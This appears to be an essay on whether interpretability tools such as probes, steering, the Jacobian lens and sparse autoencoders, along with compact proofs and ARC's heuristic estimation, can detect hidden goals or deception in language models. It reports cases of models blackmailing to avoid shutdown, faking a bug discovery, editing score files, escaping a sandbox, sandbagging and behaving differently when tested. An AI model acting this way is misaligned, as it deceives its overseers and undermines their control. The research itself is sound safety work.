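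Anthropic concluded that white-box audits, which look inside the model, should become a standard part of safety testing before release, and that tests needed to be more realistic. The comparison with Sonnet 4 suggests requiring that the new model be no worse under suppression than one already in public use. But Anthropic did not say that it had set this threshold beforehand, or what it would have done if the worst result had been 20% instead of 9%. Its account of the experiment does not mention any change to the release.

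Anthropic could next act on the internal evidence when it trained later models. The system card for Claude Opus 4.5 describes training procedures that bear on evaluation awareness and repeats the suppression experiment, which suggests that Anthropic was managing the problem during training. But anyone can count the stated suspicions of being tested in a model's transcripts, so Anthropic would have had reason to change its training even without the internal evidence.

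By 2026, when it tested Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic was using internal measurements on a larger scale. It reported internal signs that the model recognised it was being tested in about 29% of its main behavioural tests, including some where the written reasoning did not mention a test. This figure describes one model, whatever its aims, so it is not comparable to the 31% limit in the earlier example, which concerned unsafe models, even though the numbers are close. An unsafe model might recognise more of the tests or fewer.

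Anthropic also examined episodes in which early versions of the model had misbehaved. One version broke out of a restricted environment and then publicised the exploit on public websites. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that interpretability tools found active features in such cases, including ones for concealment, strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion. These findings make an innocent mistake less likely, which matters for retraining because a model that conceals things needs different training from one that misunderstands its instructions.

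According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a set of notes on the Mythos Preview card, steering the model towards positive emotions increased its destructive actions and steering it towards negative ones reduced them, which would have been hard to guess from its behaviour. The notes also describe an early tool for putting activations into words. The tool may produce false descriptions, so Anthropic treated a concept as solid evidence only when it recurred across several tokens. The companion page *Overview* explains that Anthropic restricted access to the model because of its cyber capabilities, and the interpretability findings don't seem to have determined who could use it.

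Later cards follow a similar pattern. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goal, and that its activations indicated it was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5's internal representations largely distinguished tests from real use. This had so far had only modest effects on behaviour, but Anthropic called the trend worth watching. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports no new concerning alignment properties and relies on a comparison with Fable 5, which was at least as capable overall and which Anthropic had already judged to pose very low alignment risk.

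Later in the year, when it released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because of the disclosure of incidents in which models had misbehaved during cybersecurity evaluations. Interpretability results now appear regularly in release documents, but the changes of course that Anthropic has explained had other causes.

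### The words a model is ready to say

Probes and steering experiments require someone to choose a concept first. An auditor would prefer to read what a model is representing without having to guess. The Jacobian lens, a method from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026), comes closer to this. For any activation in the middle of the network, it estimates which words that activation would make the model more likely to say, now or later.

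Suppose h is the activation at layer ℓ. A small change to h spreads through the remaining layers and shifts the final activations, from which the model chooses its next token. The Jacobian is the matrix that gives the size and direction of this shift to a first approximation. It depends on the prompt, so the researchers average it over positions in the text and over a thousand prompts:

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], for all t′ ≥ t

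Here t is the position of the change and t′ is the same position or a later one. The averaging is meant to keep what the model is generally disposed to say and remove what happens only in one context. Multiplying an activation by J_ℓ, and then by the matrix the model uses to score its next token, gives a ranked list of words. A reader sees perhaps ten or 25 of them for each layer and position.

The title refers to a theory in neuroscience that the brain has many specialised processes and a small shared workspace, whose contents all of them can use. Gurnee and colleagues argue that the representations their lens picks out play a similar role in language models. When the researchers suppressed these representations, the models still produced fluent text but struggled with more complex reasoning. As a model read a list of unrelated words, the representations included only about six of the words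 at any one time. The researchers also found a few attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that seem to specialise in passing these representations on. When the researchers inserted a concept into a model's activations, the model could report it 54% of the time. Disabling 1% of the heads cut this to 9%, while disabling random heads had no such effect. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, a guide to the method, reproduces a small example on an open model, so outsiders can try the method on models whose weights they can obtain.

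In alignment audits, the lens gave readings as models made questionable choices. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the model could not find a bug it had been asked for, so it decided to insert a fake one and present it as a discovery. The lens showed "panic" at the comma where the plan changed and "fake" at the verb "add", before the model had written anything about deception. When the model edited a score file instead of improving the system being scored, the lens showed "manipulation" as the model typed the false values.

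Gurnee and colleagues also repeated the suppression experiment on Sonnet 4.5, in scenarios where the model could avoid being shut down by blackmailing an executive over his affair. They removed the directions for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario". The share of runs in which the model said it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%, and attempted blackmail rose from 0 to 13 of 180 runs, about 7%. In most runs the model still refused because it considered blackmail wrong. The system card reported a similar rise using different directions and scenarios, which makes both results more credible. But the researchers picked their words from readings on the same six prompts they then tested, so the 7% might not carry over to other prompts.

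The same paper applies the lens to two models with planted faults. One was the reward-pleasing model from the four-team audit. At the start of its answers, even to questions like 17 times 23, "reward" and "bias" appeared among the lens's top 25 words, but they never did in a version without the planted goal. The other model had learned to cheat on coding tasks, first from invented documents about cheating and then from reinforcement learning. On ordinary coding requests, the lens's readings of this model contained "fake", "secretly" and "trick", while those of an untampered model contained essentially none of these words. On requests unrelated to code, the lens found nothing in either.

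These results are encouraging, but the researchers knew what to look for. The reward-pleasing model's list consisted mostly of ordinary words such as "chat" and "assistant", and an auditor without the answer might not have noticed the other two. A single clean comparison model is also weak evidence about false alarms, since a method that wrongly flags half of all sound models would still clear one of them half the time. The coding model already showed the suspicious words after training on the documents, before any reinforcement learning had rewarded it for cheating. The words could indicate an intention to deceive, or just recent training on a lot of text about deception, which is also common in ordinary training data.

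The lens reads only concepts that fit in a single token, and well-practised behaviour may bypass the workspace altogether. The researchers also tested a training method that complicates use of the lens. They interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5 in the middle of tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it only on the reflections, which drew on ethical principles. Its behaviour improved on tasks where nobody interrupted it, and words like "honest" became prominent in its readings. Removing those representations undid most of the improvement, which is good evidence that they mattered. But a developer who trained a model this way would also change the readings it hoped to use later as independent evidence.

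### Probes that reached deployment

In the clearest case of internal activity changing what a developer deployed, Google DeepMind wanted to detect users asking Gemini for help with cyberattacks, not hidden goals. A second language model can check every request, but that can nearly double the cost of answering. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) compares probes trained on Gemini's own activations with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge.

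The main measure is a weighted average error rate in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack. False alarms get more weight because ordinary requests far outnumber attacks. Suppose, for illustration, that one short request in 10,000 is an attack. The selected probe misses 8.6% of short attacks and flags 0.7% of ordinary short requests, so out of a million short requests it would catch about 91 of the 100 attacks and flag about 7,000 harmless requests. Only a little over 1% of the flagged requests would be attacks.

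| Detector | Weighted error | Missed long attacks | Missed known jailbreaks | Missed new automated jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 2.04% | 6.1% | 8.7% | 20.7% |
| Selected probe | 2.64% | 3.0% | 2.4% | 42.5% |
| Attention probe, trained on short inputs | 3.53% | 87.9% | 2.4% | 43.4% |
| Simple linear probe | 6.18% | 99.1% | 70.5% | 47.6% |

The selected probe's error was close to the language model's, and it cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. Sending only the uncertain cases, about 8%, to Flash gave a lower error than either alone, although the error bars are wide. Kramár and colleagues report that these findings directly informed the probes Google has since put into production.

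The probes in the bottom two rows did tolerably on short requests but missed nearly every attack surrounded by a long stretch of computer code. The simple linear probe averages its score over all tokens, so a short harmful passage barely changes the score of a long input. The selected probe scores short windows of text and takes the highest score, which largely fixed the problem without any long training examples. Training on long inputs also worked but cost 22 times as much. No method dealt well with new jailbreaks, and the researchers think that reliable resistance to attackers who adapt may be out of reach.

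In this case, cybersecurity experts could label thousands of requests as attacks or not, and the team could measure misses and false alarms on realistic traffic. The search for hidden goals lacks these advantages. Its only labelled examples come from faults that researchers planted, and the gap between those and a fault that arose by itself is probably larger than the gap between short and long inputs.

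The same laboratory's interpretability team had already reported, in March 2025, testing whether sparse autoencoders help detect harmful intent in requests. Ordinary linear probes, a simpler and less ambitious method, did almost perfectly, even on kinds of request missing from their training data. Probes that could use only a few sparse autoencoder features did worse, especially on the unfamiliar requests. The team said it would give sparse autoencoders lower priority. It later argued that interpretability should be judged by practical tasks of this kind, a view other researchers dispute.

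Results since then have been mixed. Sparse autoencoders were among the least useful tools in the 56-model audit, and DeepMind's production probes work on raw activations. Anthropic still uses sparse autoencoders, but to find things researchers haven't specified in advance. Probes can't do this, because training one requires deciding what to detect and collecting examples of it. For Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's researchers compared the model with an earlier snapshot and looked for features that had become more active on alignment tests. They found a "Fake or suspicious content" feature without anyone having to suggest it beforehand, and suppressing it made the model behave worse in several ways.

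## Whether interpretability can show that a fault is absent

If a developer runs all of these tools on a model and finds nothing wrong, the strength of that evidence depends on how often the tools would also find nothing wrong with a faulty model. In *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, Neel Nanda (2025) argued that such a result is little evidence that a model has no fault. He thinks interpretability may well find evidence of deception, but when researchers find none, he asks, "How do you know you didn't just miss it?" Nanda leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind and once believed that looking inside models was a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. He now thinks that no current method, internal or behavioural, will provide them.

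The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The tools account for only part of what a network computes.
2. Researchers build their detectors from examples of faults they already know about.
3. The fault that matters may not resemble those examples.
4. So a faulty model may often pass, and a clean result should lower the probability of a fault only a little.

Gaps in an interpretability tool don't necessarily prevent it from showing that a fault is absent. A tool that explained half of a network would still catch every fault if faults were always in that half, and a detector built from one kind of lie would work on others if all lies left the same trace. The effect of the gaps depends on their size and on whether faults fall into them.

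### What sparse autoencoders leave out

Researchers usually grade a sparse autoencoder by the share of variance it explains, meaning how much of the variation in a model's activations survives in the reconstruction. The scores often look excellent. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, explain why they mislead. In many language models a few entries of the activation vector take enormous values, often whatever the input is. These can put up to 99.9% of all the variance along a single direction, which the autoencoder reconstructs almost perfectly. If that direction holds a share w of the variance, then

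unexplained share overall ≈ (1 − w) × unexplained share of everything else

For Qwen-2.5-7B, an open-weight model, the autoencoders explained 99.96% of the variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. This unexplained share ranged from 12% to 33% across the models in this comparison. Removing the dominant direction before training the autoencoders reduced it by a third in Qwen and by less than 5% in the other models tested.

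The same direction also distorted the lists of important features. When Delisle and Tan retrained an autoencoder from a different random start, on average 47 of the 50 most important features had no counterpart in the new one. Their correction raised the share of top features with a counterpart to between 73% and 99.5% in the affected models, so this problem looks fixable. The missing variance doesn't look fixable yet.

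Some of the variance that autoencoders leave unexplained may be noise rather than part of the model's computation, but *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) suggests that some of it is structure. The paper compared autoencoders trained on text from a single domain with Google's general-purpose ones for the same models. The specialised ones explained about 15–20% more variance, and the models also performed better when they ran on the specialised reconstructions. An auditor can train a specialised autoencoder, but only for a domain that already seems worth checking.

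Features can also change when the meaning of the input does not. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, replaced one word of a sentence with a synonym and compared the 20 most active features before and after. They measured overlap as the number of features on both lists divided by the number on either. For a GPT-2 autoencoder, overlap averaged 0.37 across layers, and it fell to 0.13 when a language model rephrased the whole sentence. In one example, a request about cultivating a pathogen activated features for workplace culture after a slight rewording, so an auditor who relied on the features would have let it through. Overlap was higher for the Gemma 2 2B autoencoders, at 0.78 for synonym swaps and 0.54 for rephrased sentences. Some of the instability comes from the models themselves, since GPT-2's predicted next word changed after 21% of the synonym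 swaps.

One reply to Nanda's post suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out whatever might be hiding in the rest. Another commenter agreed in principle but estimated that existing explanations cover more like 20–50% of the tiny parts of models they describe. Even the "understood" part could contain something nobody has understood, because the exact strength of a feature's activation can carry information that its label doesn't mention.

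### Probes on unfamiliar lies

Probes do not need to explain the whole network, but what they can detect depends on the examples used to train them. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, collected three kinds of lie from Google's Gemma 3 models: false answers to factual questions under instruction, lies told while playing a character, and statements that contradict the model's own estimated belief. In the largest model, with 27 billion parameters, a probe trained on the instructed lies detected other instructed lies perfectly, with an AUC of 1.00. Its AUC was 0.46 on the role-play lies, about what guessing would give, and 0.15 on the contradicted beliefs, which means it usually rated the honest statement as the more deceptive one. Reading a different layer did not help.

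Part of this fragility comes from narrow training data. Probes also failed when the model answered in the style of a pirate or a Shakespearean character, but after training on four such styles they reached an AUC of about 0.98 on four held-out styles. Developers can therefore reduce failures caused by style. But Kumar found that probes transferred less well between kinds of lie as the models grew.

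Kumar also found that in 29–41% of the supposedly deceptive examples, the model gave the correct answer despite being told to lie. The probe scored these just as highly as the examples in which it did lie, so it may have been detecting, at least in part, the instruction to lie. A model that acquired a hidden goal in training has no such instruction in its prompt, so the probe might miss its deception.

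Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, tried to find a single probe for all kinds of deception. The best single probe they found raised AUC by only 0.032, while picking the best probe for each kind, with the answers already known, raised it by 0.108. They advise organisations to decide which threats they face and deploy probes to match. This is sensible for a company worried about, say, fabricated citations, but a developer who doesn't know what kind of deception to expect has no way to choose the probe.

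The largest test of lie detectors comes from the UK AI Security Institute. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) ran four detectors on 31 open-weight models, with up to a trillion parameters, that they had prompted to lie. All four did better on more capable models, which is encouraging because earlier evidence had suggested the opposite. They then trained 13 models to hide something, such as a belief about the user's gender, while reasoning about it openly in their chain of thought. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared. Guessing scores 0.5.

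| Detector | Balanced accuracy on trained lies |
|---|---|
| Judge that reads the chain of thought | 0.82 |
| New probe, read after a follow-up question | 0.65 |
| Two earlier detectors (one a probe, one based on answer probabilities) | 0.50 and 0.52 |

On prompted lies, the three detectors that don't read the reasoning had scored 0.81–0.85. The judge's score overstates its ability, because Cooney and colleagues chose models whose reasoning revealed their hidden beliefs. They also rechecked the earlier probe, whose developers had reported that it caught at least 96% of lies at a 1% false-alarm rate. The published code had set the threshold wrongly, and the corrected figure was 73.2%.

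When asked in the replies whether probes could reach high reliability, Nanda said he would be "shocked" if they gave more than 99% confidence on unfamiliar cases in new generations of models. He thought that level might be possible for a well-studied model in a well-studied domain where researchers know the right answers.

### Planted faults and natural ones

All of these error rates come from planted or prompted faults, which may be easier or harder to detect than natural ones.

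Researchers who plant a fault in a model to test a detector may not plant the fault they intended. A model trained to claim that the sky is green may have come to believe it, or may repeat it by reflex, and in neither case is it lying. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of published models and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they supposedly lied about. A lie detector that doesn't flag such a model may be right. Cooney and colleagues confirmed each belief in the model's reasoning, but they point out that this is circular, because proving that a model believes something other than what it says is itself a kind of lie detection. Researchers can therefore test detectors only on lies they can already catch another way. A miss rate measured this way is weak evidence of how often a detector misses lies that leave no readable trace.

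Training can also damage the model as it installs the fault. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examined a published set of models trained to follow a secret rule, for example about when to buy a car. The models were noticeably worse at chat than the original, and a judge could often tell their reasoning from the original's. Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of them on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, which did less damage. They then tried to find the rule with the logit lens, a tool that reads an intermediate activation as if it were the network's final one. The logit lens improved most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most. In a second set of 19 models, it also tended to work better when a model's general knowledge was closer to the original's (a correlation of 0.76).

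Damaged test models therefore make at least one tool look worse than it is. But Wang and colleagues also found a bias that makes tools look better than they are. Faults installed through invented documents left traces in the activations even on unrelated web text, which a natural fault might not do. So the miss rates could be too high or too low, and a developer can't correct them without knowing which.

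### Proofs built from explanations

A proof would avoid this problem, because it would cover inputs and faults that nobody had thought to test. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, showed how an explanation of a network can be used to construct a proof. They trained 151 small transformers (the type of network behind language models) to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each had one layer, one attention head and about 8,300 weights. On average they were right on 99.92% of all possible inputs.

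The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller number, so the largest number in the list usually gets most of the attention. The head then copies whatever it attends to into the output. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

A proof here consists of a program that computes a figure from the weights and a mathematical argument that this figure never exceeds the true accuracy of any model of that design. The proof's length is roughly the number of operations the program needs. The simplest program runs the model on all 64⁴ inputs, about 17 million, and gets the exact accuracy. An explanation of how the model works allows shortcuts. For instance, if the order within an input hardly matters, the program can assume the worst order instead of trying each one.

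| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) | 99.9% |
| Treat the model's parts separately | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.3% |
| Also use the structure inside the parts | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% |

The shorter proofs take millions of times less computation but guarantee less, even though the models are just as accurate. The guarantee weakens because of whatever the explanation leaves out. The program must assume that these leftovers always take the most harmful values and combine as badly as possible from one part of the network to the next. Real leftovers look like noise and mostly cancel. Gross and colleagues call them "compounding structureless errors" and identify them as a key obstacle. Much the same difficulty led the Alignment Research Center to give up strict proof in favour of estimates. The looseness is also useful to researchers, since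 a better explanation gives a tighter bound for the same effort, and *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs as a way to grade explanations.

For larger models, researchers have proved narrower results. Ladner and Althoff bounded how far an autoencoder's reconstruction of GPT-2's activations can drift when someone swaps words for synonyms. They worked one layer at a time because their methods cannot yet follow a set of inputs through the whole network. In later layers, the reconstructions were so much less faithful that they think meaningful interpretation is impossible there. Deliberate attacks also found large errors in those layers, so loose bounds were not the only cause. Retraining the autoencoder with the proof in mind tightened the bound by about 90%, but they could still guarantee only that two or three of the top 20 features would stay in the top 20.

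*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) certifies the behaviour of attention mechanisms near a given input, but its bounds loosen as models get wider, with a gap of about 30 percentage points at one layer of GPT-2, a model from 2019. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) uses automated solvers to check whether a circuit extracted from a model makes the same decisions as a short symbolic program on a declared set of inputs. It explicitly does not attempt to verify whole language models. Neither result is close to a proof about a current frontier model.

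Faster computers alone wouldn't solve the problem, because every such proof needs a formal definition of what the model should do. "Output the largest number" has one, but nobody knows how to define "pursue no hidden goal" in a way that a program could check against a set of weights. The bounds are also averages, so a guarantee of 95.3% accuracy permits failure on one input in 21, whereas the worrying failures of a frontier model may occur once in millions of inputs.

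### Combining imperfect checks

But reassurance need not be certain. The developer with a 2% prior needed only to get the probability below 1%, and several mediocre checks together might do that. Nanda himself recommends using interpretability as one of several safeguards, and he said in an interview with 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes" as one component. He thinks even a check that misses a lot adds value if its errors differ from those of the others.

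The replies to his post offered further reasons for optimism. One was that companies work hard to make a chatbot's outputs seem friendly, so the internals of a commercial model may be a more reliable guide than its words, and experiments on planted faults would understate this advantage. One commenter argued that oversight could work without proof that deception is absent, as long as it showed whether deception was rising or falling from one generation of models to the next.

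Combining checks helps more when they miss different unsafe models. Suppose each check catches half of all unsafe models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. If the prior probability that a model is unsafe is 2%, one clean result lowers it to 1.12%, which is still slightly too high to release the model. If the checks err independently, three clean results multiply the odds by (0.5/0.9)³, or about 0.17, and the probability falls to 0.35%.

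Now suppose that 40% of unsafe models have a fault that none of the checks can detect. To keep the overall hit rate at half, each check must catch five-sixths of the remaining unsafe models. All three checks then come back clean for about 40% of unsafe models (0.4 + 0.6 × (1/6)³) and about 73% of safe ones (0.9³).

| Clean results | Probability unsafe, independent misses | Probability unsafe, shared blind spot |
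|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.12% | 1.12% |
| 2 | 0.63% | 1.04% |
| 3 | 0.35% | 1.11% |
| 5 | 0.11% | 1.36% |

With the blind spot, three clean results are about as strong evidence of safety as one, and five are weaker evidence. Checks after the second catch almost no more unsafe models, but each still fails some safe ones, so unsafe models make up a growing share of those that pass every check. If the blind spot covers more than about 35% of unsafe models, three clean results no longer justify release. Three clean results are slightly stronger evidence if the checks also raise false alarms on the same safe models. They then leave the probability that the model is unsafe at 0.9%, just below the release threshold.

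The evidence suggests that real checks share errors. In the institute's lie-detection tests, probes and the detector that reads answer probabilities both lost accuracy when lies came from training instead of a prompt. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), which reports an earlier exercise at the institute, found shared false alarms. One team prepared five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on tests, and another team tried to pick those two out. The first team also gave some models odd but harmless habits, such as overusing double negatives. These habits made honest models' transcripts look suspicious and also set off the deception probes. The second team classified one of the five models correctly.

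The team did better, though still poorly, with a different kind of check, which was to train the models when the rules allowed it. Training on a single worked example of the test restored full performance in both underperformers, including one the team had missed. Some honest models also improved, so the final score was only two out of five. A portfolio probably gains more from adding a method like this than from another probe. Taylor and colleagues caution that ten models and one team are too few to estimate error rates, and estimating how often several checks fail together would take many more.

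### The standard case

If a model passes its tests but recognises that it is being tested, a developer can suppress that recognition and test again, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, uses this case to argue for work tied to concrete safety goals, and notes that simple steering did better there than more complex methods. If misbehaviour rises sharply in the second test, the developer has good reason to retrain or restrict the model. If it stays low, the developer learns less, because the steering may not have removed all of the recognition.

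Suppose, with the same stakes as before, that a developer can choose a restricted release with half the benefit and a tenth of the harm. If it starts with a 2% probability that the model is unsafe, it would restrict the model by default. It should hold the model if a check raises that probability above 5%, and release it in full if a check lowers it below about 0.56%. For a check with a 10% false-alarm rate, an alarm justifies holding the model if the check catches at least about 26% of unsafe models, but a clean result justifies full release only if it catches at least about 75%. The best probe on trained lies had a balanced accuracy of 0.65, which would mean catching 40% at that false-alarm rate. If that figure carried over to hidden goals, which nobody has shown, the probe could justify holding a model but not releasing one in full.

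The things researchers measure, such as a probe's score or a lens reading, are well defined, but "has no hidden goal" isn't. Researchers have computed these measurements on small networks and frontier models and checked them against planted faults, though the largest audit gave no false-alarm rate. Anthropic reports these measurements when it releases models. Evidence from inside a model has shaped a deployment decision at least once, with Google DeepMind's probes for cyberattack requests. Anthropic has published such evidence about hidden goals but has not said that it changed a release.

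## Estimating rare failures from the weights with heuristic arguments

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), the nonprofit behind the heuristic arguments program, wants to give a developer the probability that a particular model does something catastrophic. Like compact proofs, ARC's approach also reasons from a network's weights, but it settles for a best guess, while a compact proof has to assume the worst about whatever its explanation leaves out.

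Three things define that number. M is the model, which turns an input x into an output. D is a distribution over inputs, such as the requests the model will receive. C is a "catastrophe detector", a program that returns 1 for a catastrophic output and 0 for any other. The number is the average

p = E[C(M(x))], for x drawn at random from D.

Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* suggests building C from a group of strong language models that investigate whether the model is doing anything suspicious. A model cleverer than C might learn to fool it, and then even an exact value of p would describe the wrong event. ARC has a separate plan for that problem, and in its work on estimation it takes C as given and studies how to compute p.

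### Why sampling can't supply the number

A test of 10,000 runs with no failures is still consistent with a failure rate of about 3 in 10,000, or 30,000 failures in 100 million uses. A model with a true failure rate of one in a million would pass this test about 99% of the time and fail about 100 times in 100 million uses. A model that fails once in 10,000 uses would pass 37% of the time and fail about 10,000 times in 100 million uses, so passing the test doesn't reliably distinguish the safer model from much worse ones.

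More runs help, but slowly. It takes 3 million runs without a failure to lower the upper bound on the failure rate to one in a million, and about 11 million runs to measure a rate of one in a million with a typical error of 30%. If each run is an agent task that lasts an hour, 3 million runs add up to about 340 years of running time.

In the standard case, more runs may not help, because a model that recognises tests may behave differently outside them. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, suggest making D wide enough to give some probability, however small, to any input the model might meet in use. A model that behaves well only in tests would then have a p above zero, though it might be tiny. Suppose D gives every real input at least a billionth of the probability it has in deployment. The failure rate in deployment is then at most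 a billion times p, so to keep that rate below one in a thousand, a developer has to show that p is below 10⁻¹², which no practical number of random runs can do. Wu and Hilton add that the definition of catastrophe would have to be very demanding, since a harmless model might otherwise set off the detector by accident on some input in such a wide range.

Red-teamers search directly for bad inputs, which is far more efficient than random sampling when it works. But Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues that there may be too many possible inputs to search thoroughly. If so, a search that finds nothing, like a clean interpretability result, doesn't rule out failures.

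### Best guesses in place of proofs

ARC's alternative starts from a rule that mathematicians and physicists already use informally, and that Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, tried to make precise. To estimate the average of a product XY when nothing is known about how X and Y are related, multiply their separate averages:

E[XY] ≈ E[X] · E[Y]

A heuristic argument is a chain of ordinary deductions that uses this default wherever an exact calculation is infeasible. If someone finds a relation between X and Y, that relation overrides the default and the estimate changes.

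The main example is twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by two. A random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" are treated as independent, both hold with probability 1/(ln N)², so there should be about N/(ln N)² twin primes up to N. The same reasoning gives the same count for x and x + 1, which is badly wrong because one of any two neighbouring numbers is even. With twin primes, x + 2 is odd whenever x is an odd prime, which doubles its chance of being prime. All the known relations together raise the estimate by about 30%, and experimental counts agree with the corrected figure. Mathematicians still have no proof, which would have to rule out every relation that nobody has noticed yet.

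The method can also estimate the probability of an event without an example of it. SHA-256 is a standard function that scrambles any input into 256 bits. Finding an input that produces a particular output is computationally infeasible, but if the inputs to each step of the function are presumed independent, every output is equally likely, with probability 2⁻²⁵⁶. ARC hopes to estimate the probability of catastrophes in a similar way. In its simplest illustration, the detector fires only if three independent conditions all hold, and each holds for one in a million inputs, so the detector fires with probability 10⁻¹⁸. Measuring that rate directly would take about 10¹⁸ random inputs, whereas about 3 million are enough to estimate the probabilities of the three conditions separately.

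*A Bird's Eye View of ARC's Research* calls proof "too strict of a standard to be feasible". For example, if an explanation leaves 100 small errors, each equal to +1 or −1, a proof must allow for a total of 100. If the signs are presumed independent, the expected total is 0, with a typical deviation of about 10. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) tried this on the small networks from the compact proofs. Its explanation roughly followed one of the proofs but approximated the error terms instead of bounding them. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* reports that the estimates came much closer to the true accuracy than the proven lower bounds did.

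To get this closeness, a developer gives up the guarantee. The probability from a heuristic argument doesn't account for the chance that someone has overlooked a relation. In the example of neighbouring primes, the default argument gives near certainty to a false conclusion. A new argument can even make an estimate worse, for instance by including only one of two relations that cancel out. Christiano and colleagues wanted a general program, a "heuristic estimator", that would take a quantity and a set of arguments and return a best guess. They listed six properties it should have, such as ignoring repeated arguments and never contradicting a proof it has been given, and knew of no estimator that had all six.

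### The first test, on small language models

Wu and Hilton tested methods for estimating rare failures on cases where they could measure the true rate. They used three small language models, with one, two and four layers, and eight simple recipes for generating inputs, such as random hexadecimal characters or random English words. A "failure" meant that the model's top choice for the next token was one particular token. They found the true rates by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs, and kept tokens with rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method then had to estimate these rates with a budget of 65,536 runs, with which plain sampling would nearly always have returned zero.

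Two of the methods used importance sampling, which means sampling more often from inputs where failures are common and then correcting for the oversampling. Suppose a model fails only when its input contains a word that appears in one input in a million. A tester can run 1,000 inputs that all contain the word, find that 200 fail, and divide the 20% by a million to estimate a failure rate of one in five million. Both methods used gradients to find which tokens pushed the model towards the target. One chose each token separately. The other changed an input step by step, using a search taken from a known jailbreaking technique, so it could pick up combinations of tokens.

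The other two methods fitted a distribution to the model's internal activations or final scores and extended it to the rare event, so they did not need to find a failing input. The better one, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, split each final activation into two parts: the part along a direction that favours the target token, and the remainder. It assumed the two were independent, combined every first part with every remainder, and counted how often the target token would get the highest score. In this way, 65,536 runs of the model yielded about 4.3 billion artificial activations.

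The two importance sampling methods performed best, followed by Quadratic Logit Decomposition. The simplest method, which assumed a normal distribution for the gap between the target's score and the top score, was barely better than predicting a constant. Of the two importance sampling methods, the one that chose tokens separately worked better on the smaller models, and the step-by-step search worked better on the larger ones, probably because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens.

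This was an awkward result for ARC, since red-teamers already search for bad inputs. Wu and Hilton argued that methods that don't search are still worth developing, because no search would succeed in a case like SHA-256, and because training a model to lower a search-based estimate amounts to ordinary adversarial training. They also acknowledged that the test was artificial. The input tokens were independent of each other, and the failure was a single token, which a developer could filter out. Developers worry about behaviour that involves long outputs and actions in the world.

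Wu and Hilton's scoring has also drawn criticism. They gave an estimate q of a true rate p a penalty of p/q − ln(p/q) − 1, which is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. The penalty is infinite for an estimate of zero, which the search methods often gave, so they rescaled each method's estimates using the known true rates. Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that a developer wouldn't have those rates. They devised a score that stays finite at zero and lets the user decide how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate.

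They also tested a different estimator in the same setting. It breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones, so that a one-in-a-million event becomes, say, six successive one-in-ten steps. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, it beat the strongest earlier method on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more, Quadratic Logit Decomposition could do better, because it tends to overestimate rare events. A developer who worries more about missing a catastrophe than about a false alarm might reasonably prefer Quadratic Logit Decomposition, even though it is more biased.

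Wu and Hilton always took the model's top-scoring token, so each input had one fixed output. Deployed models usually choose at random among likely tokens, so the same request can produce a thousand harmless answers and then a harmful one. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues say current safety evaluations disregard such rare outputs, and they propose a method for estimating their probability. An estimate for a real product would have to cover both rare inputs and rare outputs to the same input.

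### The matching sampling principle

After the 2024 test, ARC needed a clearer way to tell whether its estimates were any good. In 2025 it adopted a target, that reasoning from the weights should never do worse than random sampling for the same amount of computation. In outline, the matching sampling principle states that for every network design there is an estimator, and for every setting of the weights a short explanation, such that the estimator

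1. takes no longer, up to a constant factor, than 1/ε² runs of the network,
2. has a squared error of at most ε² times the variance of the network's output,
3. and is mechanistic.

Here ε sets the accuracy. With ε = 0.01, the estimator can take as long as 10,000 runs and must be as accurate as the average of 10,000 random runs. The explanation may be about as long as the list of weights and as unreadable to a person. ARC intends it for the estimator to use, while most interpretability researchers want explanations that people can understand.

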